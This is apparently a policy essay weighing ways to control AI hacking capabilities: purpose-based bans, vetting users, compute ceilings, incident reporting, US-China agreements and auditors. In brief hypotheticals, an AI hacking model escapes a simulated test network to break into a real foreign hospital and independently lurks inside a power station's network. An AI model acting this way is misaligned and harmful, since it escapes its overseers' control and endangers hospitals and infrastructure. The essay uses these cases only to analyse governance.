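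A list of what is banned can leave gaps. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when projectiles delivered it, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. But a ban on a well-chosen purpose can work. A 1995 agreement forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, without limiting how powerful a laser may be, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far.

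Inspectors could not check such a promise by looking at the model. For technologies like AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments watch what others do instead of what they possess, and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. A blackout is easy to observe, but proving who caused it can be hard, because attackers work through other people's computers and some criminals work for governments. Breaking into a power station to read its files also looks much like breaking in to shut it down. The United States and China both spy on foreign networks and would presumably insist on continuing.

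A rule against blacking out cities hardly needs to mention AI, since the harm is the same when people do the hacking themselves. A purpose-based prohibition is the closest match to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would therefore do very little to contain AI. The United States, as the leading power, would keep its models and its lead. It might even benefit from the prohibition, because its economy depends so heavily on networks that others could attack.

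### Limits on users

Governments could allow the hacking model but make its developer check who uses it, much as American law requires laboratories to register before they keep the Ebola virus. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done this voluntarily. These checks would let the hospital's staff use the model while keeping it from the ransomware gang. The intelligence agency would probably get access too, because its own government would write the rules.

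Every country with a company that could build such a model would have to take part, which for now mainly means the United States and China. If China stayed out, the limits would last only until a Chinese company released an equally good model. If a company broke the rules by releasing a model for anyone to download, the violation would be easy to see but impossible to undo. Sales to the wrong customers would be harder to catch, because they would show up only in the company's own records, which could be wrong because some customers lie.

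The free-speech protections that weakened American controls on encryption might also cover open-weight models. Vermeer thinks a policy is at risk once national security conflicts with the interests of the country's own companies. Limiting who can use a model causes less of this conflict for a company like OpenAI, which can still sell to approved customers. A developer that publishes its models' parameters cannot check who uses them, so these limits would in effect ban its most capable models.

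This form of control suits the leading power best. That country would keep the capability, and its companies would decide which foreign hospitals and banks to protect. An Indonesian official might reasonably object to hospitals in Jakarta having to wait for approval from companies in California. Guaranteed access for foreign defenders would address part of that objection, as help with civilian nuclear energy addressed a similar one from members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

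### A ban on a class of systems

A ban on a class of weapons is simple to state, but a model that attacks networks doesn't belong to any obvious class. The usual proposal is to ban models above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button". It would measure size by the number of calculations used in training, because regulators can count these without first working out everything a model can do. Its methods include a worldwide register of advanced chips, checks on buyers, limits on production, and chips that need a licence to keep working, though some of this hardware doesn't exist yet.

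Proposals of this kind often mention a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for training. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that rate, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach the ceiling in about three days, but it would be very hard to hide. A secret data centre with 760 chips, the number at which the November 2026 chip rule starts to apply, would need just over a year.

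This advantage for inspectors would not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the number needed for one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same were true of language models, the number would fall sixteenfold in three years, and the secret data centre would need 24 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts keep lowering the ceiling to compensate. Each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under the rule and require inspectors to find smaller data centres.

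A ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations would also come too late for some models. In 2024, Meta used nearly four times that many to train Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A ceiling also wouldn't distinguish the hospital from the gang, since both would be denied the next hacking model and keep the current ones.

The leading power would give up the most under such a ban, because its companies would have to stop while everyone else caught up to the limit. American leaders would have good reason to accept it only if they feared losing control of AI more than losing their lead. They would need China to stop as well, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment to help enforce the limit.

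### Reporting incidents like outbreaks

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that people have been judging American and Chinese diplomacy by the wrong standard, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline suited nuclear weapons, which a handful of states own, keep in known places and control through a chain of command. Most AI risk is different because people all over the world use the models and no chain of command controls them. Yang would have liked the two countries to build an early-warning system.

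The idea of mandatory reporting comes from public health and has little to do with the ban on biological weapons. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that may threaten other countries. The duty is the same whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so a government can report one without admitting that it did anything wrong.

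Suppose the hacking model escaped a simulated network during a test and broke into a real hospital abroad. Under a similar rule for AI, the company would tell its government, which would tell other governments what had happened and how to protect their own hospitals. This would be useful even if nobody could agree whether to restrict the model. Outsiders could partly check whether companies and governments followed the rule, because a hospital that finds an intruder can report it too.

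However, a detailed warning can do harm if it describes a flaw before hospitals have repaired it, because attackers learn about the flaw too. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Governments have another reason to keep quiet, because their own spies may be using the flaw. A duty to report also depends on governments' willingness to comply, as the United States found when it asked Russia about the death at the Siberian plague centre.

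Incident reporting would hardly change which country is strongest. The leading power would be somewhat embarrassed, since the country with the most advanced AI companies would probably have the most to report. That it would lose so little may explain why incident reporting is the form of control the United States and China have started on.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The American announcement uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. Yang describes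 the channel as little more than an open line between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff.

The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if an automated attack on a military network looked like the start of a war.

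In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) does not count the September agreements as arms control. They include no verification or enforcement, they would not slow AI development in either country, and they would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She sees them as confidence-building measures, which the Cold War superpowers also used. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental war.

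In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The agreement he described goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

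The November understanding is a small purpose-based prohibition and, like most such prohibitions, it is hard to verify. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in one minute is "involved" in the decision. Nobody outside the command post would know how long the officer took, and Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe AI's role in controlling nuclear weapons.

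It is also unclear whether the understanding would cover the hacking model. If the model got into a Chinese power station's network on its own and waited there, each government could decide for itself whether that was a "major military action". Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why it was possible. But it also means neither country has yet agreed to give up any advantage in AI.

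### Lewis's doubts and the case for auditors

Lewis, writing for CEPA in August 2026, described calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He thinks governments must first share a fear and then agree that they need to act on it. American and Soviet leaders had lived through the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis. China has expressed concern about AI but, in Lewis's view, seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.

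Lewis would also keep the negotiations small, since each extra participant makes agreement harder. He would not start at the United Nations or let companies take part on equal terms with governments. But he expects that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join, and he thinks an agreement without China would be worth little.

Countries willing to negotiate might do so to hold back a rival. Lewis warns that China could enter talks to slow the United States down, and says that in talks on conventional weapons it always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China could do the same with AI by proposing a size limit just above the largest model its own companies could train, which would restrict only American companies. The United States could likewise propose a register of advanced chips, which would mostly inconvenience companies that rely on smuggled ones.

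Lewis cites the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan as an example of what can happen when a government has to judge from a distance. Satellite pictures and soil samples had seemed to show that the plant was making weapons. (Lewis says biological weapons, but American officials had accused the plant of making an ingredient for nerve gas.) Outside observers can tell even less about a data centre, which looks the same whether it is training a model for hacking or for translation.

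*The Tragedy of Productivity* supports Lewis's pessimism. It compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI worse on most of them. It also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. However, the ratings are one author's judgement, and countries at war are the least likely to show restraint.

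Lewis may be wrong to require a shared fear, since no biological version of the Cuban missile crisis came before the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments could agree on that treaty because they cared so little about the weapons, so it gives only limited hope for AI. The meetings in September and November, after Lewis wrote, show that China is willing to talk, but whether it would accept limits is still unknown.

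One possible answer to the problem of trust is to give auditors access to the main AI companies. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Checking is easier for AI than for biology because only a few companies build the most capable models, while laboratories worldwide handle dangerous microbes. Auditors could test the hacking model before its release, see which customers had access to it, and compare the company's training records with the electricity its data centres used.

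Auditors inside an AI company would face the same conflict between proof and secrecy that inspectors would have faced in Merck's research laboratories. They would most need to see the company's parameters and training methods, which are its most valuable secrets.

Software also changes much faster than a factory. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a country could pass an inspection, then install a forbidden version as soon as the inspectors left. Devices that reported every change would make this harder, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like cheating. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods will confirm what a program does without revealing how it works.

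Auditors in companies would also not see what a military laboratory did with its own copy of a model. They would therefore be more useful for checking limits on users, incident reports and perhaps a ceiling on training than for checking promises about war. They would not remove Lewis's political objection either. American auditors might reassure Americans, but the Chinese government would want somebody it trusted inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American government would want the same at Moonshot and Zhipu.

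Rivals have accepted limited inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors visit sensitive sites but ended the visits after a set period, partly so that neither could study the other's forces indefinitely. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could start by checking facts that reveal little about how a model works, such as how many chips a data centre has and how long they have been running. Those facts might be enough to verify a limit on training, but they would not show whether anyone was using the hacking model to protect hospitals or to attack them.
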